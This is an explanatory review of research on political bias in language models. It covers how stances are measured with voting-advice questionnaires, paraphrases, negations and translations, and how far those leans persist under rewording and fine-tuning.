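# Persistence of Political Bias in Language Models under Rewording and Fine-Tuning, and What It Means for Reliability

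## What political bias in a language model is, and when it counts as persistent

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their output sometimes favours one side on political subjects such as taxes, migration and abortion, and researchers call this political bias when it is systematic. On some topics, but not all, the model still favours the same side after somebody rewords the question or trains the model further. This matters to anyone who uses a model for political work, such as summarising party manifestos or sorting letters from constituents, because a test for bias is only useful if its result still holds when the wording changes or the model is trained further.

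### How a model is made, and where a lean can enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most companies publish little about this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, followed by 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material and a final stretch of long documents. The result is called a base model.

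A base model continues text, which does not always produce an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. The tendency to continue text also interferes with political questionnaires. After "Abortion should be legal. Agree or disagree?" a base model may write the next survey question instead of answering.

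In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Next comes preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers where a person or another model preferred one. One method trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, then uses a reinforcement learning method such as PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs themselves. Recent models, including Olmo 3, also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A stance on migration can't be checked this way, so this last stage doesn't directly reward any political side, though it could still shift the model's stance by accident.

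A political lean can enter at any of these points. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) identify both the training text and the people whose ratings steer preference optimisation as sources of bias, and add that the bias is often unintended. A newspaper or a ministry may then fine-tune the finished model for its own task. Lambert notes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, though they are a tiny amount of text compared with the several trillion tokens of training text. The people who prepare these examples may not be thinking about politics.

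### Why the same question can get two answers

At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose "agree" has a probability of 70% and "disagree" 30% at T = 1. Roughly three users in ten will read "disagree". The probability of "agree" rises to about 84% at T = 0.5 and falls to about 60% at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. In longer texts, each draw also affects later ones, because every token becomes part of the input for the next. An essay that opens with the drawbacks of a policy will probably continue differently from one that opens with its benefits.

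Researchers can handle randomness in a model's answers by asking the same question many times and reporting the share of each answer, or by switching the randomness off. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) does the latter, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (the starting number for the random draws). This requires fewer runs, but it makes a 51 to 49 split between answers look the same as a 99 to 1 split, even though a trivial change of wording could reverse the first and would barely change the second.

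Switching off the sampling doesn't remove every difference either. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists causes that a seed can't control in a commercial service: changing batches of requests, small numerical differences, and possible changes of model version. The application may also add remembered conversations or retrieved documents, so the model receives a different input even though the visible question is the same. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical differences have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Near-even answers are therefore the least steady, even when the question isn't reworded.

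### Stance, bias and worldview

A stance is the position that an output takes on a policy statement or topic: support, oppose or neutral. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a topic-level bias, which is a systematic lean to one side on one policy topic, such as migration, from a political worldview, which is a set of stances that is consistent across topics. For example, a model's output might regularly favour strong environmental protection, which most European observers would place on the left, and also long prison sentences and more police powers, which they would place on the right. This model has two biases but no single left or right worldview. Someone who knew only about its environmental bias and inferred that it also leaned left on crime would be wrong.

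*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of bias. It draws on political science, where an ideology is a stable and coherent set of political ideas, so a model that argues for both sides does not count as biased. Because the test includes reversed statements, a model that agrees with both a statement and its political opposite shows no lean. The figure for each side is the share of its statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. The score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, and ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, the left-wing figure is 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, the right-wing figure is −0.2. The score is then (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3.

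A model that agrees with everything scores zero, which seems correct, but the model with the green and punitive biases can also score zero because its two leans cancel. Faulborn and colleagues report economic and cultural scores separately, which helps only when one of the cancelling topics is economic and the other is cultural. Measuring bias by topic is more useful in practice. If an office uses a model to summarise letters about policing, the model's law-and-order lean is a problem regardless of what it writes about forests.

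### The instruments

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and receive two scores, one economic (left to right) and one social (authoritarian to libertarian). Researchers often give it to models because it is short, public and well known, but it has a poor reputation as a research instrument. Faulborn and colleagues object that its makers have documented little about how they developed or pretested it, that some statements are loaded, and that others have no obvious connection to politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). They compare it with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

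Voting advice applications put the parties in the place of the test designer. A voter answers questions on concrete policies, and the application compares the answers with those the parties or candidates gave. Germany has the Wahl-O-Mat. Switzerland has Smartvote, whose 2023 edition contained 75 questions, among them whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Most have four possible answers, worth 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no). Barmettler gives the questions to models and computes their agreement with a party by squaring the differences:

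agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model − party)² / 100²)

On a single question, "yes" and "rather yes" get an agreement score of about 94, while "rather yes" and "no" get about 44. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which answer is left-wing. But the result applies to only one country and one election, so a model whose answers are close to those of the Swiss Greens can't automatically be placed in American politics.

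Both instruments confine the model to a few fixed answers, which users seldom do. A study can instead let the model write freely and then score the text, usually with another program because there may be tens of thousands of texts. Faulborn and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand, and checked it against 264 more that two of them had labelled independently. They also discarded every answer on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.9, about a third of the data. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but the discarded answers are probably the evasive and mixed ones.

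An LLM judge is a general language model that scores replies according to written instructions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a rubric with five kinds of bias, one of which is language that goes beyond factual disagreement to dismiss the user's viewpoint. The choice of judge can change the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's own judge with OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same material. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them was friendly and neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked.

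### What "neutral" could mean

A lean is a lean away from something. Studies use at least five baselines, and often leave the choice implicit:

- The centre of a scale or a party system. This can be the zero point of the PCT, the midpoint between parties, or the average position of a parliament; Barmettler uses the answers of 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council. Such a centre moves with every election, and Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are a political position too.
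- Public opinion, taken from surveys or from referendum results. If 70% of voters favour a measure, it isn't obvious whether the neutral model supports it always, supports it in 70% of its answers, or declines to choose.
- Expert evidence. This works for factual questions and gives out on questions of value.
- Balanced treatment. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias by LLM judges, borrows Wikipedia's rule: present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, keep the tone impartial, and do not state seriously contested claims as fact.
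- Equal approval. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ask people on opposite sides of an issue to rate a response. They look at the responses for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and among these they call neutral the one that both sides approve of equally.

The same text can count as unbiased by one baseline and biased by another. An article that gives equal room to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to its rebuttal looks balanced, but it misreports the evidence. Stray and colleagues distinguish questions of fact, such as whether climate change is occurring, from questions of values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes. They also note that nobody has really argued that the zero point of a political test, or the distribution of public opinion, is neutral. Which baseline fits a given use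 is disputed, but much about persistence can be settled without resolving that. If a model's answers favour a carbon tax under forty different wordings, they are consistent whichever baseline is chosen.

### Reliability, validity and trustworthiness

The terms for judging such measurements come from the testing of people. Three American professional bodies have published joint standards for such testing since 1966, according to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A test is reliable if repeated and equivalent measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but does not give a correct weight.

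Whether a measurement is reliable depends on what counts as repeating it. Asking about someone's mood on Monday and again on Tuesday does not repeat a measurement, because moods change. Likewise, whether a German translation of an English question repeats it depends on the claim being tested. The claim "this model favours a carbon tax" presumably applies to any language, so a different answer in German counts against it. That answer would not count against the narrower claim that the model favours the tax when asked in English.

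Whether a measurement is valid depends on what it is supposed to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between a broad idea (here, political bias), an explicit definition of it, the instrument used to measure it, and the numbers the instrument yields. Two teams may disagree about a model's bias because of poor measurement, or because they defined bias differently and so measured different things. Wallach and colleagues also insist that users of an instrument recheck its validity in each new context. For example, a questionnaire score may accurately describe how a model answers questionnaires but be a poor guide to bias in its news summaries.

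High reliability can hide a lack of validity. Suppose a model tends to pick whichever option comes first. If every question lists "agree" before "disagree", its answers will be consistent, but they will reflect the order of the options rather than the model's political views. Researchers can detect this by reversing the order, but not by repeating the same question.

An output is trustworthy when a person has good grounds to rely on it for a particular purpose. A steady political lean doesn't make a model's output trustworthy, but someone can find the lean, warn about it and perhaps correct for it, just as the owner of a scale that reads two kilos too high can subtract two kilos. An unsteady lean can also do harm because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a single answer, and users usually see only one.

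### When a lean persists

A lean persists if it keeps its direction, and roughly its size, across a stated set of changes. These may be further training or prompt perturbations, which are controlled changes to the input such as a paraphrase, a negation, a new order of answer options or another language. A claim of persistence is incomplete unless it specifies the changes, because a lean can survive many paraphrases but disappear after brief fine-tuning, or the reverse. Size matters because a model that goes from supporting a policy in 90% of its answers to supporting it in 55% has kept its direction but lost most of its lean.

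It also matters which thing is stable: an individual answer, the direction on a topic or the overall score. If every single answer stays put, the direction and the score must too. Short of that, each can hold while another fails, as these invented cases show:

| What holds | What fails | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Topic direction | A model takes the left side on five environmental statements and the right side on five about crime. After fine-tuning it does the reverse. The score is zero both times. |
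| Topic direction | Individual answer | A model supports four of five climate measures before and after a rewording, but first opposes the fuel tax and then the wind subsidy. |
| Individual answer | Topic direction | A model opposes a cap on migration under every wording, while its answers to the other four migration questions switch sides. |
| Topic direction | Overall score | The environmental answers stay on the left while those on taxes and crime move far enough right to change the sign of the total. |

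Rewording a question leaves the model unchanged, so if the answer changes, either the wording affected the measurement or the model had no settled stance to measure. Fine-tuning alters the model, so a different answer afterwards may reflect a real change in its stance. To judge whether it does, a researcher has to know how much the answers varied before fine-tuning. If support for a policy already swings by ten percentage points between paraphrases, a shift of five points after fine-tuning is no evidence that the training had any effect.

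## Do answers survive rewording? Tests with closed policy questions

Rewording is easiest to study with closed questions. A researcher gives the model a policy statement and two labels, such as "agree" and "disagree", then changes one thing about the prompt and checks whether the model's label changes. Ceron and colleagues built the ProbVAA dataset for this purpose, and later researchers have reused the data and the method. Across these tests, a model's single answers change fairly often, its leanings on particular topics change less often, and its overall leaning seldom changes.

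### How the ProbVAA test works

ProbVAA contains 239 policy statements from voting advice applications for parliamentary elections held between 2021 and 2023 in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. Most concern concrete measures, such as a heavier tax on air traffic or a voting age of 16. Each statement has five other versions. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases, and native speakers wrote a negation, which adds "not", and a semantic opposite, which reverses the meaning without a negation word, for example by replacing "allowed" with "banned". The models received all versions in English translation because their developers had not trained them to follow instructions in the original languages.

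Each version goes into six prompt templates. Three contain a direct question, such as whether the model agrees or disagrees. The other three are classification tasks in which the model labels the statement "beneficial" or "harmful", or "favorable" or "detrimental", to society in the long run. Each template also has a copy with the labels in reverse order, making twelve in total. With 239 statements in six versions each, this produces 17,208 prompts. Each model answers every prompt 30 times, for a total of about half a million answers.

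Under a given template, a statement counts as reliable only if it passes five tests:

- The 30 answers show a clear majority.
- The paraphrases get the same stance as the original.
- The stance stays the same when the labels swap places.
- The negation gets the opposite stance.
- The semantic opposite gets the opposite stance.

Ceron and colleagues use a bootstrap to decide whether a model's answers to a statement show a clear majority. They draw 30 answers at random, with replacement, from the model's 30 answers and record the share that are positive. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the shares form a confidence interval. The majority is clear if the interval contains neither 0.45 nor 0.55. If 24 of the 30 answers are positive, the interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.93, so the statement passes. If 19 are positive, the interval runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.80, which includes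 0.55, so the statement fails. A statement needs about 22 of 30 answers in the same direction to pass, which a model answering by coin toss would reach less than 2% of the time.

The last step is to sort the statements by topic. Annotators assigned 193 of them to one or more of eight policy areas and marked whether agreeing with the statement supports the policy or goes against it. The score for a topic is:

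stance = (supporting statements the model agrees with / all supporting statements) − (opposing statements the model agrees with / all opposing statements)

The paper describes the second count loosely, but this reading gives the intended scale, from −1 (against the policy) to 1 (for it). ProbVAA has 24 statements that support more environmental protection and 8 that oppose it. A model that reliably agrees with 18 of the 24 and 2 of the 8 scores 18/24 − 2/8 = 0.5. A model that agreed with all 32 would score 0, whereas a plain count would classify 75% of its answers as pro-environment.

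Statements that fail a test count in the denominators but not the numerators, which moves the score towards zero. A score near zero can therefore mean that the model's reliable answers cancel out, or that it has hardly any. To separate the two cases, Ceron and colleagues mark every topic on which a model has fewer than six reliable statements on average.

### Results for the models of 2023

The test covered six chat or instruction-following models: Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5. ("7B" means 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.) For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements, each in four versions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of answers. It is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. A consistent respondent gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation,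 so kappa for those pairs should be strongly negative.

| | Original and paraphrase | Original and negation | Original and opposite | Same stance under all six templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
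| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | – |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students when statements were paraphrased, but only about half as good at reversing its answer when the statement was reversed. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because kappa adjusts for how often each answer occurs. A person who agrees with 70% of the statements and reverses every answer scores −0.72 rather than −1, and the students, only one of whom gave English as a first language, came close to that score. The two 7B models did no better than random answers on negations and opposites.

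Larger models did better on most of the tests. Llama 2 70B gave a clear answer to more than 80% of the statements, compared with about 40% for Mistral 7B and Flan-T5. After all five tests, the two 7B models had reliable answers to fewer than six statements on most topics, too few to say much about their politics. Ceron and colleagues also tested base models, which produced no reliable answers.

The four larger models leaned steadily in one direction on some topics. All four favoured a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection, though the two larger Llama models favoured environmental protection only moderately. Those two and GPT-3.5 also leaned towards law and order, a right-wing position. Support for a liberal economic policy and for restraint in public finance was milder. No model had a clear stance on restricting migration, and only Flan-T5 had one on an open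 foreign policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview. The migration result is weaker than the others because it rests on only 16 statements, eight in each direction, so a few failed tests are enough to erase a lean.

All six models date from 2023 or earlier. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may not share Llama 2's weakness with the word "not".

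### Newer models and other questions

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used the ProbVAA statements to test four models from 2025: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion. They changed only the grammar of the statements, whereas an ordinary paraphrase changes several things at once. For example, they turned a sentence into the passive, moved one part to the front ("It is the vaccination certificate that..."), or wrote "make a request for" in place of "request". They also kept the negated and opposite versions of the statements. The models rated each version 30 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A model counted as having a clear lean if the 95% interval for its average rating lay entirely outside a neutral band from 3.7 to 4.3.

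Changing a statement's grammar while keeping its meaning typically shifted the smaller Gemma model's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the construction, and the larger model's by 0.5 to 0.9. Ratings of two different policy statements typically differed by more than 2 points in the smaller model and about 1.7 in the larger. Random sampling accounted for less than half a point in both. A statement's content therefore affects its rating more than its phrasing does, but phrasing has a larger effect than random sampling.

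Reversals remained the harder test. Among pairs in which both versions got a clear answer, the answer failed to reverse in up to 27% of cases for the smaller Gemma model, up to 19% for the larger, and up to 23% and 14% for the two Qwen models. Combining a negation with a change of grammar raised the error rate further. With a sentence that opens "What the organizers should not be able to request is...", it was 29% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 48% in the smaller one.

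The larger models' answers shifted less, partly because they stay closer to the middle of the scale on everything. For the "It is..." construction, the variance due to wording is about a third of the variance between statements in both Gemma models. The larger Gemma model is no steadier on this construction relative to how strongly it distinguishes one policy from another, though it is steadier on passives by the same measure.

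Huang and colleagues also used a method called activation patching to look for where in the model wording takes effect. They ran a model on the original statement and stored its intermediate values at the end of the prompt, the point from which it produces the rating. Then they ran the rewritten statement, replaced one component's values with the stored ones, and measured how far the ratings moved back toward the originals. If the two sets of ratings were d₀ apart before the replacement and d₁ apart after it, the restored share is 1 − d₁/d₀. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer restored the most, and the pattern was similar for rewrites that keep the meaning and rewrites that reverse it. Different rewordings thus seem to affect the answer through the same parts of the network. The result does not show where the shift begins, because a late layer's output at that position holds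 nearly everything the model has computed for its answer, and replacing it would restore the old rating whatever had caused the change.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as Kashmir, Crimea and the blockade of Qatar. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Grok-3-mini. The researchers asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they added an argument against that stance, added arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changes altered the stance.

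That figure probably understates how well stances survive rewording, because an added argument is new information, and changing an answer in response is not clearly a fault. Adding the opposing argument changed 45 stances, while reversing the question changed 27, eight of them in Mistral 7B and none in GPT-4o or DeepSeek. However, some of the 24 issues are easy, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, and consistent answers to those are not very informative.

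The three plain wordings measure this more directly. In 42 of the 216 combinations, at least one wording got an answer opposite to the model's majority answer, or the model had no clear majority answer. These cases cluster by issue. They include eight of the nine models on Kashmir and none on seven other issues, among them the treatment of migrant workers in the Gulf and alleged human rights violations in Xinjiang.

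In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian parliamentary motions and compared the votes with those of the parties. To test wording, they kept the motions unchanged and varied the instruction in five ways: adding detail, using three other pairs of labels, and reversing the label order. Models with around 7 billion parameters changed their vote on a noticeable share of motions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. Those two also put nearly all the probability on one label, which is probably why their votes were stable. In every model, the broad pattern of agreement, highest with parties on the left and lowest with those on the right, hardly changed.

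Faulborn and colleagues tested 89 statements in three versions each: the original, a rewording and one taking the opposite political position. They put ten different openings before each version, which made 30 prompts per statement. The instruction-tuned models stayed left of centre or close to neutral whatever the opening, though GPT-3.5 moved more than the others. The base models changed sides depending on the opening, so their scores on such a test mostly reflect the prompt. Base Llama 2 7B, for example, came out moderately left when the prompt requested an opinion and strongly right when it began "Please respond".

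The least stable results come from rating scales. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models play a typical social media user and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine and passages from news articles. As a check, they reworded the prompt and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong support. After converting the ratings back, they found an average difference of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news. Changing only the random seed made almost no difference.

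A one-point difference on a five-point scale is large. When the same models played a left-wing and then a right-wing user, their average ratings of tweets with persuasion techniques also differed by about one point. The comparison is rough, since opposite changes cancel in that average but not in the check. Antelmi and colleagues changed the wording and the direction of the scale together, so their results can't show which caused the difference. The scale is a plausible cause, because a model that tends to choose "4" would endorse a tweet on the original scale and oppose it on the reversed one.

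None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent model in them is GPT-5, from 2025.

### How totals can hold while answers flip

These results are in tension with a well-known criticism of the PCT. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that a model's answers change with the instruction in front of the statement, especially with how firmly it makes the model choose one of the offered options. Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024), as summarised by Huang and colleagues, also found that some paraphrases of PCT statements turned a model's agreement into disagreement. Alali and colleagues report that Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero (2024), in *The Elusiveness of Detecting Political Bias in Language Models*, conclude that a model whose answers vary with wording may simply understand the concepts poorly, in which case those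 answers would not be evidence of political bias.

Both sets of findings can be true, because one concerns single answers and the other concerns totals. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on 65% of the 239 ProbVAA statements, and a rewording flips 15% of its answers at random. About 36 answers change, but some go from left to right and others from right to left, so the left-wing share only falls to about 60%. The model is unstable on single statements but keeps a modest left-wing lean overall. On a topic with ten statements, the same rate of flipping changes one or two answers on average and sometimes three or four, which can be enough to remove a lean.

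In Alali and colleagues' data on the blockade of Qatar, no model's majority stance changed under any of their methods. Yet Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini each contradicted their majority stance on at least one of the three plain wordings, so a user who chose that wording would have read the opposite of the model's "stable" stance.

This reconciliation works only if the flips are more or less random, since a change that pushes all the answers the same way does not cancel in the total. Flips caused by different writers' paraphrases are probably close to random, but those caused by a new answer format are not, because the format applies to every question at once. Consistent with this, the party pattern in Chen and colleagues' motions survived five versions of the instruction, all of which kept the choice between two labels. Faulborn and colleagues found that requiring a rating from 1 to 5 shifted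 political scores much more than other changes to the opening did, and in no consistent direction. So the criticism by Röttger and colleagues does apply to totals when the format changes, and a score from a forced-choice questionnaire should not be used to infer what the model writes when it can answer freely.

Lunardi and colleagues' conclusion holds best for single statements and for small models. If a model answers yes to one version of a question about Kashmir and no to the next, there is little reason to think it has a view on Kashmir. A lean across hundreds of statements is harder to explain as confusion, because confused answers should not consistently favour one side unless the questionnaire is written so that some simple habit of answering produces a lean.

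### The habit of agreeing

One such habit is saying "agree" to everything. A few imaginary respondents show which tests would catch it:

| Respondent | Repeated sampling | Paraphrase | Swapped labels | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Always picks the first label | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Reacts to the topic and overlooks "not" | passes | passes | passes | fails |
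| Has a stance on the policy | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A study that uses only paraphrases can't distinguish a respondent with a settled view from one who gives the same answer whatever the statement says, and would give the second a perfect score for stability. This is why the gap in the ProbVAA results matters. A kappa of 0.89 under paraphrase looks like a settled view, but the −0.36 under negation means that the same model often agreed with both a statement and its negation, or rejected both.

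A habit of agreeing can also look like left-wing bias. In the voting advice applications behind ProbVAA, left-wing and centrist parties tend to agree with the statements, while right-wing parties tend to disagree. A model that agreed with everything would therefore match the left better than the right, even if its answers had no political content. Ceron and colleagues checked for this by separating the statements a model reliably agreed with from those it reliably disagreed with. The models matched left-wing parties best in both groups, so agreement bias inflates the left-wing result but does not account for all of it. In Llama 2 70B, the reliable disagreements matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones.

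Chen and colleagues did not write reversed motions, so their test lacks this safeguard. A model that voted "for" every time would have kept its vote under all five instructions, provided it understood the labels. They observe that models with a strong tendency towards one vote change that vote less often, as we would expect from a fixed habit. Stability under rewording is therefore weaker evidence of a political lean in their test than in ProbVAA, even though their test has far more questions.

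A habit of agreeing with statements cancels out in Faulborn and colleagues' score, but it could still affect their comparison of questionnaires. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the contrast to framing, but a readiness to agree would explain both answers just as well. The two statements also do not strictly contradict each other.

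A model can fail the negation test because it is biased toward agreement or because it overlooks the word "not". A model biased toward agreement will accept both a statement and its negation but seldom reject both, while one that overlooks negation will do either, depending on the topic. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by reporting how often a model accepts both versions and how often it rejects both, instead of a single kappa.

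### Counting only the steady answers

Dropping every statement that fails a test reduces noise, because an answer that depends on the order of the labels contains no information about politics. But users have no such filter, so they see the unsteady answers along with the steady ones.

Suppose a model answers 12 of the 32 environmental statements reliably, all on the green side. On the other 20, its answer depends on the wording and is green half the time. The model is then green on 100% of the reliable statements, but a user who asks about all 32, each in one arbitrary wording, gets about 22 green answers, or 69%. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the bias look much firmer than it is across all 32 statements. The topic score in ProbVAA partly corrects for this by keeping the 20 unsteady statements in the denominators. If the 12 reliable answers are agreement with 10 of the 24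 supporting statements and disagreement with 2 of the 8 opposing ones, the score is 10/24 − 0/8, or about 0.42.

Ceron and colleagues find that, in every model except GPT-3.5, stances vary less across templates when only the reliable statements are kept, and they take this as a sign that the results are valid. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, because a statement that passes five tests under one template usually has a very lopsided split between its two answers and would be expected to get mostly the same answer under another template.

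The choice of what to count can change which model looks more consistent. Huang and colleagues compute flip rates only from pairs in which both versions got a clear answer. By that measure the larger Gemma model does better, with a flip rate of at most 19%, against 27% for the smaller one. But the smaller model gave a clear answer nearly every time, and the larger one only slightly more than half the time. On their worst rewrites, the smaller model was both clear and consistent for about 70% of all statements, and the larger one for less than half.

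That does not make the smaller model more trustworthy. The larger model's ratings varied little from sample to sample, so many of its "unclear" answers are probably steady ratings near the scale's neutral midpoint of 4. A model that stays neutral on a policy under every wording is also persistent, but a flip rate that excludes unclear answers leaves out this kind of persistence.

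## Changes of language, loaded terms and information about the user

A paraphrase doesn't change a question's meaning, so a changed answer is a fault. Other changes to a prompt add information, and a different answer can be reasonable if that information is relevant to the question. A question in Portuguese probably comes from someone in Brazil or Portugal, where the laws and parties differ from those in Britain. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" can refer to the same people, but only the first term stresses that they broke the law. A user who mentions being conservative may want to know how a policy looks from that standpoint. Whether a country should adopt a carbon tax may depend on the country, but whether the tax reduces emissions doesn't depend on the user's politics.

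Even a reasonable change in a model's answers matters to people who rely on them. A political lean found with neutrally worded English prompts may be weaker or stronger in Greek, or with the heated terms that many users choose.

### One request in sixteen languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, for a total of about 74,000. The position was "environmental policies" for climate change, for example, and "migration flows" for immigration.

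The researchers then worked out where the neutral passages lay between the two argued sides. They first used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Then they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights so that the sum s came out high for the ten passages in favour and low for the ten against. Finally they applied the same weights to the neutral passages and converted each sum to a score:

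score = 2 / (1 + exp(−s)) − 1

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0, which is halfway between the two sides. A sum of 1 gives a score of 0.46, which is closer to the case in favour. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral passages, standardised and averaged over three embedding models.

This method uses each model's own arguments to mark the two ends of a debate, so nobody has to decide in advance where the centre lies. But the ends can move. If a model argues weakly against a policy in Thai, its "against" passages lie closer to the middle, and the neutral point shifts even if the neutral passages are no different. The probe is also imprecise on single passages. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.31 to 0.37, while two raters correlated with each other at 0.64. When scores were averaged by topic, the probe's correlation with human raters rose to between 0.51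 and 0.77.

Amayuelas and colleagues compared the influence of language, topic and model using a variance decomposition, which splits the spread of the scores into parts associated with each factor. If French passages scored higher than Greek ones on every topic, that would be an effect of language alone. If they scored higher on immigration but lower on energy, that would be an interaction between language and topic.

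| Source of the spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences among the ten passages of one combination | 88.0% |
| Interaction of language and topic | 6.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Language alone | 1.0% |
| Everything that involves the choice of model | 1.4% |

The last four rows make up the systematic variance, 12% of the total. Language accounts for 7.4 points of it and the choice of model for 1.4, so language matters about five times as much as the model. But the difference between one prompt and the next affects a single passage far more, which means language does not largely determine what a user reads. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the other 88% to the wording of the prompts, since it hardly changes at a temperature of zero. However, they estimate that at most 45% of it is common to all models given the same prompt. The rest could be each model's particular reaction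 to a prompt, or noise in the probe.

Nearly all of the language effect depends on the topic, so no fixed correction for a "French lean" or a "Greek lean" would work. On immigration, the neutral passages were most favourable in French and least in English. The widest gap between languages was on democracy, where the Arabic passages were closest to the case for democratic governance and the Japanese passages were furthest from it.

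The models share much of this pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's results with a correlation of 0.61, although the models came from nine developers in five countries. This may be because text in each language carries its own associations and all developers train on similar text. The translations may also contribute. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases once into each language, and every model received the same translations, so an odd word choice would push all 11 models the same way. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language. Translation could therefore explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it.

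Amayuelas and colleagues compared the opinions models express in each language with those of its speakers in the World Values Survey and found no significant match on any of 11 topics. With only 16 languages, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

### Uneven help for the two sides

The same passages also show whether a model argues equally well for both sides. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared 12,318 pairs of one passage for a position and one against it, and marked 14.5% as uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of the pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other eleven topics. Uneven pairs favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side, and all 11 models leaned that way. Amayuelas and colleagues don't classify the sides as left or right, but on these three topics the favoured side is the one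 that left-wing parties in Europe and North America usually take.

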